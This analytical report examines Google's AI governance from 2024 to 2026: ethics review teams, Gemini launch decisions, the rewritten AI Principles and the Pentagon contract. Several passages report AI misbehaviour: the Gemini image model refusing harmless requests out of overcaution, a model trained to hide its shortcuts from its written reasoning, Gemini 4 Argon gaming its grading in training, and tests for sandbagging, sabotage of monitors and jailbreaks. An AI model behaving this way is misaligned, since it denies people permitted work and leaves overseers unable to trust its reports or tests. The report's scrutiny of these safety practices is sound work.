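Google also made some of its launch rules more definite. Pichai wrote in April 2024 that the company was standardising its requirements for AI features, and by 2025 it required any application that generated audio or video to include a reliable way to identify the result as AI-made, such as the SynthID watermark. A product team can't easily argue with a rule like that, because it's clear whether the application has a watermark. RESIN's reviewers often had to rely on phrases such as "overall harm", which a determined manager could dispute for weeks.

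Google was therefore probably right that it had become better at testing products and enforcing precise rules about known problems, but it has not shown that ethical review became stronger. Product testing cannot settle some of the hardest questions under the AI Principles, such as whether to sell a surveillance tool to a particular government. Those questions require someone who is independent enough to make an unwelcome judgement and has enough authority for managers to act on it. RESIN had only some of that authority, and Google has published nothing to suggest that its former members gained more authority in trust and safety.

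### What became of the team's members

After leaving Google, Tangdall went to Salesforce, where she conducts ethics reviews of generative AI before it launches, according to Digital Summit's conference biography, *Sara Tangdall*. In her five years at Google, she had reviewed hundreds of products and been the ethics reviewer for several of its flagship generative AI launches. She left at a time when most of Google's reviews were about generative AI.

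Gennai later left Google and became head of risk and responsible AI at the consultancy T3, according to her speaker profile. The notes for *105. Jen Gennai* (2025), an episode of the podcast Leading Transformational Change, list her experience of "internal pushback" as one of its subjects. In a later episode of the podcast Product Rising, she argued that governments were making progress on rules for AI, but that too few people were seriously considering how AI changes the way we think, learn and communicate. The notes for the two episodes do not mention the breakup of her team.

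Reena Jana, who had managed content and partnerships for RESIN, stayed at Google and became head of AI transparency in trust and safety. SXSW's *Reena Jana*, a festival biography, adds that she sits on Google's "central AI Principles review body" for new applications. This suggests that some form of central review continued after most of the reviewers had moved, though the biography may be out of date and does not explain what the body can decide.

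## Who approved the Gemini releases, 2024 to 2026

Google did not disclose who gave final approval to Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. Two months later, a feature of the Gemini app failed publicly, and the company had to explain why.

### The image generator of February 2024

At the start of February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Users soon noticed that the app often gave historical figures the wrong race. When they asked for German soldiers from 1943, some pictures showed Black and Asian people in wartime German uniforms. The app also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

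Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president whose division ran Search and the Gemini app, gave the technical explanation in a company post the next day. The feature used Imagen 2, a successor to the model that Google had withheld in 2022. Google had tuned the feature to avoid the known faults of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures, and to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world. Raghavan said the feature failed partly because the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range of people was obviously wrong, such as those about a particular historical group. The other cause he gave was that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

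Raghavan did not explain what the tuning involved. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested to the Washington Post that Google might have been adding hidden ethnicity terms to users' requests or favouring pictures of people with darker skin. If the app was rewriting requests, a review of the image model alone could have missed the fault. Because Google reviewed models and applications separately, both sets of reviewers could easily have overlooked such a problem.

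The failure was an overcorrection of Imagen's earlier bias towards lighter skin and gender stereotypes. A tester who only checks whether pictures of doctors are varied enough will miss that the model also varies its pictures of the German army. The tests also need to include requests for which the safeguard should do nothing. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told a group of developers in early March that the company had "definitely messed up" and blamed mainly a lack of thorough testing.

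Google had broken up the Responsible Innovation team the month before, but the feature must have been in development well before then. No public evidence shows that a reviewer objected to the feature or that the breakup removed a check.

Pichai responded on behalf of the whole company in a memo to employees at the end of February. He called the app's biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, more robust evaluations and red-teaming, and technical recommendations. He did not name the people who approved the feature or identify the step in the old launch process that failed, so outsiders couldn't check whether Google had fixed it. The standard launch requirements he announced in April were probably part of the fix.

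Hassabis said in late February 2024 that he hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but Google did not let the app generate people again until the end of August. The restored feature used Imagen 3, which the RSC had reviewed. Paying subscribers got it first, in English, and the app still refused to generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Google was willing to hold back a popular feature for six months, but it did so only after users had found the fault.

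In October 2024 Pichai moved the Gemini app's developers from Raghavan's division to Google DeepMind. He wanted faster feedback between the model and app teams, and faster deployment of new models. One executive, Hassabis, was now responsible for both. This resolved some of the confusion over accountability left by Pichai's April reorganisation, but the laboratory that trained Gemini now also controlled the best-known Gemini product.

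### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and called the release experimental. It did not publish a model card, the document that describes how a model was tested and where it fails. Fortune (2025) asked Google for an explanation at the time, and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, later compiled a timeline.

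| Date in 2025 | What Google did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Said it had tested the model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming" | Fortune |
| 3 April | Said, through Gemini's head of product, that the model had no card because the release was experimental | PauseAI |
| 9 April | Did not answer questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing | PauseAI |
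| 16 April | Offered essentially the same model as a "preview", with a card that did not mention outside testing | PauseAI |
| 28 April | Added that outside testers had taken part, without naming them | PauseAI |

The tests Google mentioned on 2 April were the developers' own and the assurance evaluations, the same two kinds it had used for Gemini 1.0. There is no particular reason to doubt that they took place, but the public had no results for the first three weeks.

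Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" but, within days of its release, opened it to everyone who used the free app. The label would better fit the gradual deployment that Google (2025) called "a critical risk mitigation" on 22 April, in answers to a questionnaire for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Google described testing a product internally, then releasing it to trusted testers outside the company, and then opening it to a small share of users. A model with as many users as Gemini 2.5 Pro can do as much harm as a finished product, whatever Google calls it. If a model card is due only when an experiment ends, Google can also decide when the card is due.

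When the card came out, Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called it meagre. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then stop publishing results for versions adapted for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Google's competitors also disclosed little. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

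In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and 15 other companies had agreed to assess their models for severe risks before deployment, to be open about how they did this, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played. They could withhold details that would increase the risks or reveal sensitive commercial information. According to Fortune, Google had also committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations. The signatories asked Google to set a timetable for publishing future safety reports.

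Google DeepMind replied in a statement to Time that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it told Time that it had given the institute the model only after the 25 March release.

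Google had a technical defence for the late model card, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing, but it is a weak one. Businesses and researchers need to know a model's weaknesses when they start using it, and three weeks is a long time in a field where a model may lead for only a few months. The complaint about testing was stronger, because a government institute that first sees a model after release can still find faults for Google to fix but can't influence the decision to launch. Even this may not have been a breach, since the commitments did not require a government test in every case. But Google at least owed the public an account of who had tested the model, and it took several months to give one.

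One test result shows why the delay mattered. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless developers add protections. Because a model may reach such a level between tests, testers also use a lower alert threshold as an early warning. The technical report on Gemini 2.5, published that June, disclosed that the Pro model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind expected that a later version might reach it within months, and sped up its work on protections in response. The model stayed on release throughout, which was correct under the framework because an alert requires a plan but doesn't forbid a launch.

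### The Launch Review forum

In its February 2026 progress report, Google wrote that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". This wording is plainer than anything Google had written about the RSC and its models. It describes a launch gate, meaning that a new Gemini model could not be released until the forum approved it.

The forum seems to have become public between February 2025 and February 2026. In the February 2025 progress report, Google attributed launch decisions to executives who had examined the test results and remaining risks. In its answers to the OECD that April, it wrote that outside testers' findings went to "governance groups". Google named no group in either document. The forum could be older, since companies often name a meeting years after it begins, as DeepMind did with its first review group.

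Google has not explained whether the forum replaced the RSC. It did not list the council when it described its governance forums in 2026, though Google DeepMind had described the council as active two months earlier. Most likely, the council examines the ethics and safety assessment, and the forum then makes the final decision. According to the technical report on Gemini 2.5, the council "informs release decisions", which suggests that someone else makes them. It is also possible that the same executives sit on both, or that the forum is the council's old release meeting under a new name.

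The distinction affects who could refuse a release. If the council advises and the forum approves, the vice-president for responsibility, who co-chairs the council, might object to a model and the forum could still approve it. Google has not published the forum's membership or voting rules, nor said whether its members include the people responsible for meeting the launch date. Without these details, outsiders know that a model needs the forum's approval but little about how hard that approval is to get.

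Applications go through a different process, for which Google described three kinds of check: launch infrastructure (the systems through which teams release their products), central reviews by risk experts, and launch forums for particular kinds of application. Launch infrastructure is potentially the strongest check, because software can block a release until a team completes a required step. Google's privacy review worked in a similar way. The central expert reviews seem to be the closest successor to RESIN's work, and may be what Reena Jana's biography calls the "central AI Principles review body". Google called the application reviews systematic, whereas in RESIN's time many teams could choose whether to request a review.

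The same model can need very different protections in different applications. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in the Chrome browser, it required the user to confirm payments, purchases and posts on social media. It also limited which websites the agent could use for a given task, and added a second AI model to block actions that did not match the user's request. A forum that looked only at the underlying model would have had no reason to consider most of these protections. When Google connected Gemini to users' personal data, it made the connection optional and let people have conversations without personalisation.

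The AGI Futures Council, the advisory group of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, is the least involved in individual launches. Google says its subjects include how to spread the benefits widely, priorities for technical safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and agreement on national and international standards.

Including directors is an advance on 2018, when the highest body Google mentioned was the executive council, because directors can question a chief executive in a way that reviewers can't. But in 2024 shareholders had asked for something more specific, a board committee required to oversee whether managers carried out the AI Principles. The Futures Council has a much broader scope, and half its listed topics concern opportunities. Google called it a complement to the launch forums and gave it no role in appeals, so a reviewer who lost an argument over a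 Gemini release would have no obvious reason to take the dispute to the council.

### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with an accompanying safety report, and documented the release much better than it had in the spring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that it contains more essential information than earlier cards. The parliamentarians' letter and months of criticism from others may have contributed to the improvement, but Google did not credit anyone.

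Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of severe risk: information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; machine learning research, where a capable model could speed up the development of more dangerous ones; and harmful manipulation. It also includes exploratory work on misalignment. Google had added manipulation to the framework two months earlier, in its third version. This category concerns models that can change people's beliefs or behaviour so effectively, over many conversations, that someone could use them to do severe harm.

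The testers concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the critical levels, though it had again passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google called the evaluations the most comprehensive it had carried out on any AI model, and cited them as the reason it had "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". They showed that Gemini 3 was better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and better protected against misuse for hacking. It was also less inclined to flatter users or agree with them when they were wrong.

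This time the UK AI Security Institute had early access, and Google named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the independent evaluators. Outside testers could in principle have found a serious fault before the launch, but they reported their findings to Google, which decided whether to launch. In its 2025 answers to the OECD, Google said that outside groups designed their own tests and that it used the results to reduce risks and improve its internal evaluations. For Gemini 1.5, some groups had worked full time and others one or two days a week.

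Outside testers' involvement also depended partly on Google's judgement. Under the version of the framework that applied to Gemini 3, Google DeepMind would involve external parties "where required or appropriate". A regulator could make outside tests a condition of release, but the framework left Google free to invite the institute to test one model early and the next one late.

Nothing Google published suggests that a test delayed Gemini 3 or changed the terms of its release. A model that passes its tests ought to launch, so this isn't evidence of a weak process, but the release doesn't show what the forum would do with a model that failed.

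### Delays and restrictions in 2026

The next year offered more promising cases, because Google held several models back. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned launch in June 2026. According to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), Google was testing the model with partners in July and intended to launch it "as soon as it's ready". Google gave no safety reason for the delay, and a disappointing score against a competitor's model seems at least as likely a cause as a reviewer's objection.

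Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is a clearer example of caution. Google DeepMind announced this model for finding and repairing software weaknesses in July 2026, and decided not to offer it to the public. It explained that the technology was "dual-use" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*), meaning that attackers could also use it to find weaknesses. Only governments and trusted partners could join the pilot, which was meant to give defenders a head start and limit misuse. Google restricted the release because of the model's purpose, so it would probably have done so whatever the tests found. It also gave up less revenue than if it had restricted a general model, since the natural customers for such a tool are security teams.

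Releasing Gemini 4 Argon was a harder decision because Google wanted to sell it to everyone. On 30 September 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for programming, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it at first. They got access through the Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a way for selected Cloud customers, government agencies and security firms to find and fix weaknesses with Google's most powerful models.

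Journalists described the restriction as a safety measure. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, in Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model from the public for now. *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) added that wider access had to wait for further tests of safety and performance. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that Google would expand access, starting with AI Ultra subscribers, once it was convinced that the model was robust enough.

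Google made Argon generally available on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement. In a second post, Kavukcuoglu said that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it. Unlike the suspension of the image generator, this delay came before the public had the model. But 13 days gave defenders little time to repair software, and gave Google little time to correct a serious fault and retest the model. The sequence looks more like a planned staged release than a launch that reviewers had stopped. A staged release also suited Google commercially, because it could publish impressive benchmark scores in a week when its competitors were releasing models, and finish its safety work afterwards.

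Google was under a lot of pressure to finish quickly. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) said that the company was trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a shake-up in DeepMind's leadership. If the Launch Review forum insisted on the extra fortnight despite this pressure, it deserves credit. Google has not attributed the decision to the forum or any other body.

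### The safety report on Gemini 4

Google had the documents ready for Argon's general release this time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page dates the model's card 13 October, the day of the release. Partners had already been using the model for almost two weeks, but they were few and had agreed to test it. That is a much better use of a limited release than the "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

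Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. Its three chapters on deliberate misuse cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, and each has a section on independent outside testing. The report also covers protections against misuse, including how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A launch decision should consider these protections as much as the model's abilities, because two models with the same knowledge of biology can pose very different risks if a few clever prompts can extract it from only one of them.

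The report also covers loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The testers examined how much of its own AI research Google was already doing with AI. They found that some parts were becoming automated, but humans remained involved and the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. This is reassuring for now, but testers will need to check again with each model.

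Google's testers also examined whether the model could detect that it was being tested and might deliberately underperform. A reviewer of Imagen in 2022 didn't have to worry about this. A launch review works only if the test results predict how the model will behave after release. If a model hides what it can do during testing, the forum could follow its own rules and still approve a dangerous model.

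One check on this is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but developers can easily spoil that evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which developers penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so the problem would have seemed to be shrinking to anyone reading the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the training had partly taught it not to mention its shortcuts. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

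The results for Argon itself were mostly good. In tests designed to elicit sabotage, the model did not sabotage the systems that monitor its safety. In rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading. This is a milder fault than sabotage, but it is relevant because a model that games its grading in training might do the same in a safety test. Google published these results the day it released the model to everyone, so it evidently did not consider them a reason to wait.

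Among the Gemini releases from 2024 to 2026, the image generator is still the only one for which Google publicly linked a long delay to a specific fault. Users found that fault after the feature had launched. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, tests triggered an early warning, and Google released both models, as its rules allowed. A reviewer's objection may explain Argon's two-week gap, but Google could settle the question only by publishing what the forum knew on 30 September and what had changed by 13 October.

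## The rewritten principles and the transfer of DeepMind's responsibility team

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 AI Principles with a shorter text and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. Until then, a reviewer could tell a product team that weapons were prohibited. In August 2026 the press reported that Google would move about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that covers law, public policy and lobbying. The group tested Google's models and studied their effects.

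### The two texts compared

Google's *AI Principles*, as rewritten in 2025, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It keeps most of the seven objectives from 2018 in shorter form under these headings, but no longer prohibits the four classes of application banned in 2018.

| 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks and downsides | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks |
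| Avoid unfair bias, especially over race, gender, income and other listed characteristics | Avoid unfair bias, with no list |
| Test for safety, and monitor after release "in appropriate cases" | "Rigorous" design, testing, monitoring and safeguards |
| Offer feedback, explanations and appeal, under human direction and control | "Appropriate" human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms |
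| Give notice, consent and control over data | Promote privacy and security, and respect intellectual property |
| Uphold scientific excellence | Apply the scientific method, with "rapid iteration" and open inquiry |
| Limit harmful uses, judged by four factors | No equivalent |
| No technology likely to cause overall harm, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | Only the general weighing of benefits and risks |
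| No weapons | No equivalent |
| No surveillance that violates accepted norms | No equivalent |
| No technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight meant to align AI with those principles, with users' goals and with social responsibility |

The rewritten principles are better in some ways. Google no longer limits its monitoring of AI systems to appropriate cases, and it has added a promise about intellectual property. Removing the ban on overall harm changed little, because the ban already weighed harms against benefits. But Google also dropped its promise of an explanation and an appeal for people harmed by automated decisions, which attracted far less attention than the change about weapons.

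The human rights clause changed in a less obvious way. The 2018 version ruled out products whose purpose violated human rights. The 2025 version made respect for human rights one of the aims of Google's oversight, alongside "user goals". Google did not explain which should take priority when the two conflict, as they probably would if the user were a police force that wanted to identify protesters.

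The rewrite presumably bound DeepMind too, since its Responsibility and Safety Council applied Google's principles.

### Google's reasons and the critics' answer

On the day Google changed its principles, James Manyika, who oversaw Google Research, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, explained why in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025). They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. The G7 countries, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had also published frameworks that companies could all follow. Finally, they cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They believed that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

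Only the last reason has much to do with weapons. A company can decline to put its technology in missiles even if that technology is as common as the mobile phone. The international frameworks mostly cover how to manage risk, so they don't replace a decision about which products to refuse. The argument about competition supports dropping the ban if one accepts that democracies will need AI weapons and that Google should help to supply them. Google could have made that case openly, but the post did not mention the weapons clause.

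Manyika and Hassabis promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to consider whether a job needed custom research or relied on general-purpose, widely available technology. The second promise keeps part of the seventh objective of 2018, but it appears in a blog post, not in the principles. They also pointed to Google's terms of use, which prohibit illegal uses of its services.

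Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over the April 2026 Pentagon agreement, made the fullest argument against it in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He objected that a promise to weigh benefits against harms is not a principle, because people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

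Hassabis told employees that the principles had not changed. Turner replied that Hassabis had co-written the post introducing the new principles. These dropped the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis's claim was a strange one to make to people who had joined a company with a published ban on weapons, though he might have meant that the central test was the same. The first row of the table supports this reading, since "exceed" became "outweigh" and little else changed.

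### A ban and a weighing in a reviewer's hands

Under the 2018 text, a reviewer assessing a proposal for software to steer armed drones would have had to decide whether its principal purpose was to injure people or directly help others do so. If it was, the reviewer would have had to reject the project, regardless of the payment or military advantage. To reject the same project now, the reviewer has to estimate the harm and the benefit and argue that the benefit does not substantially outweigh the harm.

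On paper, this test favours caution, because a project whose benefits only slightly exceed its risks should fail. In practice, the main benefit of military work is national security, and an enthusiastic manager can rate that benefit as high as needed to pass. The reviewer, who probably has no experience of military planning, lacks the knowledge to dispute the rating.

Rank also matters more when reviewers have to weigh two things than when they apply a rule. A junior reviewer can point to a rule and ask a vice-president to explain why it doesn't apply. But when they have to compare two large and uncertain quantities, the vice-president's estimate is as good as the reviewer's and will usually prevail. A ban is also easier for everyone else to enforce. The employees who protested against Maven could tell from the contract that they were working on drone footage, so they could object without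 seeing an internal risk assessment.

Fixed rules have drawbacks. Someone has to interpret them, and the phrase "principal purpose" left lawyers a lot of room to argue. They can also rule out things that most people would accept. Turner, who wanted firm limits, was careful to allow missile defence. And a company that refuses all weapons work has no influence over how an army uses the weapons it buys elsewhere. These are good reasons to narrow the ban, but Google removed it entirely.

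### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

Google was already supplying AI for unclassified military work. By December 2025, the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel that ran on the Gemini chatbot, according to IBTimes UK. A Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 gave the department's AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", Turner wrote. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation that only foreign companies had received until then, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Anthropic went to court over the label.

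Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, a source told Bloomberg, in *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Formally the company amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon access to its models through a software interface for classified work. The main terms that have become public are these:

- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
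- The technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, and "should not be used for" them.
- Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
- Google will adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

Experts told Nolan that the second term, though it looks like a limit, places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and might have weakened the guarantee elsewhere in it. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* also contrasted the two companies on the filters, reporting that OpenAI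 had kept full control of its safety systems.

Allowing only "lawful" uses is a weaker limit than it sounds. American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers, and with a capable model they could combine scattered records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Legal experts told Nolan that this would in practice be mass surveillance. The contract requires only that such profiling be legal, whereas the reviewers who piloted Google's surveillance test in 2022 would have had to ask whether it was necessary and proportionate.

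It is not clear that the 2018 principles would have stopped the deal. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and Google had always said it would keep working with the military in other areas. Under the old seventh objective, a general-purpose tool that rivals also sold was one of the easier things to approve. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal admitted to Nolan that present models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. But a reviewer enforcing a ban would have had a strong reason to insist that the contract include the ban in binding language, while a reviewer without one could only recommend this.

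A reviewer cannot apply the new test to military uses that nobody will disclose. Military users work on classified networks, and Google has agreed that it may not veto what they do. On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees warned Sundar Pichai in a letter that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Turner later argued that the arrangement also removes warnings that might trouble an ethics-minded executive, since no official will tell Google when Gemini has helped to choose a target.

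The promise to adjust filters also affects the launch reviews. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, assesses a model with its protections in place. If the government later has some of those protections removed, soldiers could be using a version whose risks the forum never assessed.

Google responded that it was doing what its competitors did. Its spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company supported work such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity, and that selling access to commercial models on standard terms was a responsible approach. Google also said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without human oversight. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the head of global affairs,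 defended the contract to employees. After what had happened to Anthropic, refusing would certainly have been expensive. That better explains why Google signed than why it accepted the terms, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

### The drone contest Google left

However, on 11 February 2026, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It had submitted its entry a few weeks earlier, and the entry was among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, from records its journalists had seen, that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

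So reviewers could apparently still help to end a weapons-related project a year after Google dropped its weapons ban. Turner acknowledged this, writing that Google seemed to have a review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes". The contest was a favourable case for a reviewer because everyone knew what the product was for, Google would have built it to order, and the prize was small for a company of its size. None of this was true of the classified agreement, under which Google supplied a general model and the customer would decide later how to use it.

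Google told the government it was withdrawing because of a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which republished more of the Bloomberg report. That may have been partly true, or a polite excuse to an important customer. Google did not use the withdrawal to set a public precedent, and employees who wanted to know whether the company still refused any weapons work learned about its best example only from a leak, the day after Google had signed the classified deal.

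### A proposal that nobody evaluated

Turner spent two months trying to give the company an alternative, a 25-page set of contract terms and oversight rules. The terms would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific targets. A seven-member review body, chosen by Google's chief scientist, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Google Cloud, whose business was at stake, would have held two seats.

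The proposed body would have had no veto. Pichai could overrule it, but a yearly report to all employees working on AI would list each time he did. Google could abolish the body only after giving notice and disclosing which of its findings remained unresolved. Turner had noticed how quietly Google removed the 2018 bans and wanted to make that harder to repeat. The proposal was more modest than the outside council of 2019, and more practical because Turner had worked out what would happen to the body's advice.

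Hassabis received the proposal on 1 April and asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it. By Turner's account, one of them passed it to junior colleagues, who liked it but expected an answer to take months, and neither senior official gave an assessment before Google signed the Pentagon deal. This is only Turner's account, and Turner acknowledged that some legitimate complication might explain the silence. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had also repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon (*Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*). If those managers believed this, an elaborate plan for negotiating with the Pentagon would have seemed less urgent.

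Hassabis had come to distrust this kind of structure. He had once tried to place DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. By Turner's account, Hassabis later concluded that such a board would probably fail when a hard decision came, and that it was better to take part in the company's decisions as an executive. Turner answered that an executive in that position faces the same pressure, and also has company shares, old friendships and no published record of the decision. The contract supports Turner on this point. Hassabis was such an executive and had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, yet Google got no binding limit on them in the contract.

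Employees also tried public pressure. About 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google Research had signed an earlier petition to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, and the April letter to Pichai eventually drew around a thousand signatures. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind's staff in Britain had begun trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. Several people besides Turner resigned. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, called leaving "unavoidable" in a farewell note quoted in Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026).

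Similar pressure ended the Maven contract in 2018. This time Google kept the deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. The earlier protest still had an effect in the spring of 2026, when some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because they remembered that it had withdrawn once, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. But OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say that refusing would change little.

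### New leadership in August 2026

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, was taking charge. Dean and several other senior researchers announced that they were leaving. Dean had signed the same pledge on autonomous weapons, but Turner noted that nothing public connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

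Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that the change came as models were running late and pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic was growing. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and one of Gemini's leaders had gone to a competitor. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), some people at the company blamed the delay partly on low morale. In Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), employees said the fight over defence contracts had also been bruising. Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026) described how authority shifted from London to California and two competing explanations of why Hassabis stepped back.

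After the change, the people who tested Gemini had a new chief whose most obvious task was to release models faster. Kavukcuoglu had publicly argued for building safety in from the start, so there is no reason to assume he was indifferent to it. But it is harder for testers to report a result that would delay a release by three weeks when the laboratory is already months late.

### Ninety people move to global affairs

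Three weeks later, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, roughly 90 people, into global affairs. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The transfer was due in early September as part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google.

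The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for instance by checking whether a chatbot would give real help to someone trying to make a weapon. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Members told managers that the move could compromise the independence of this research and reduce their access to the work of Gemini's developers, which would make it harder to know what to ask. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reported a worry about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Some members asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind. Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

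Google denied that its safety work would suffer. It said that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This argument has some merit, because trust and safety was already in global affairs, along with most of the reviewers from the old Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), so people who studied models would now share a division with people who reviewed products.

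The move also reversed Google's earlier reasoning. In April 2024 Pichai moved responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. By August 2026 the company was praising closeness to other responsibility teams. Either arrangement may be better, but Google did not acknowledge in either announcement that moving closer to one group meant moving away from the other.

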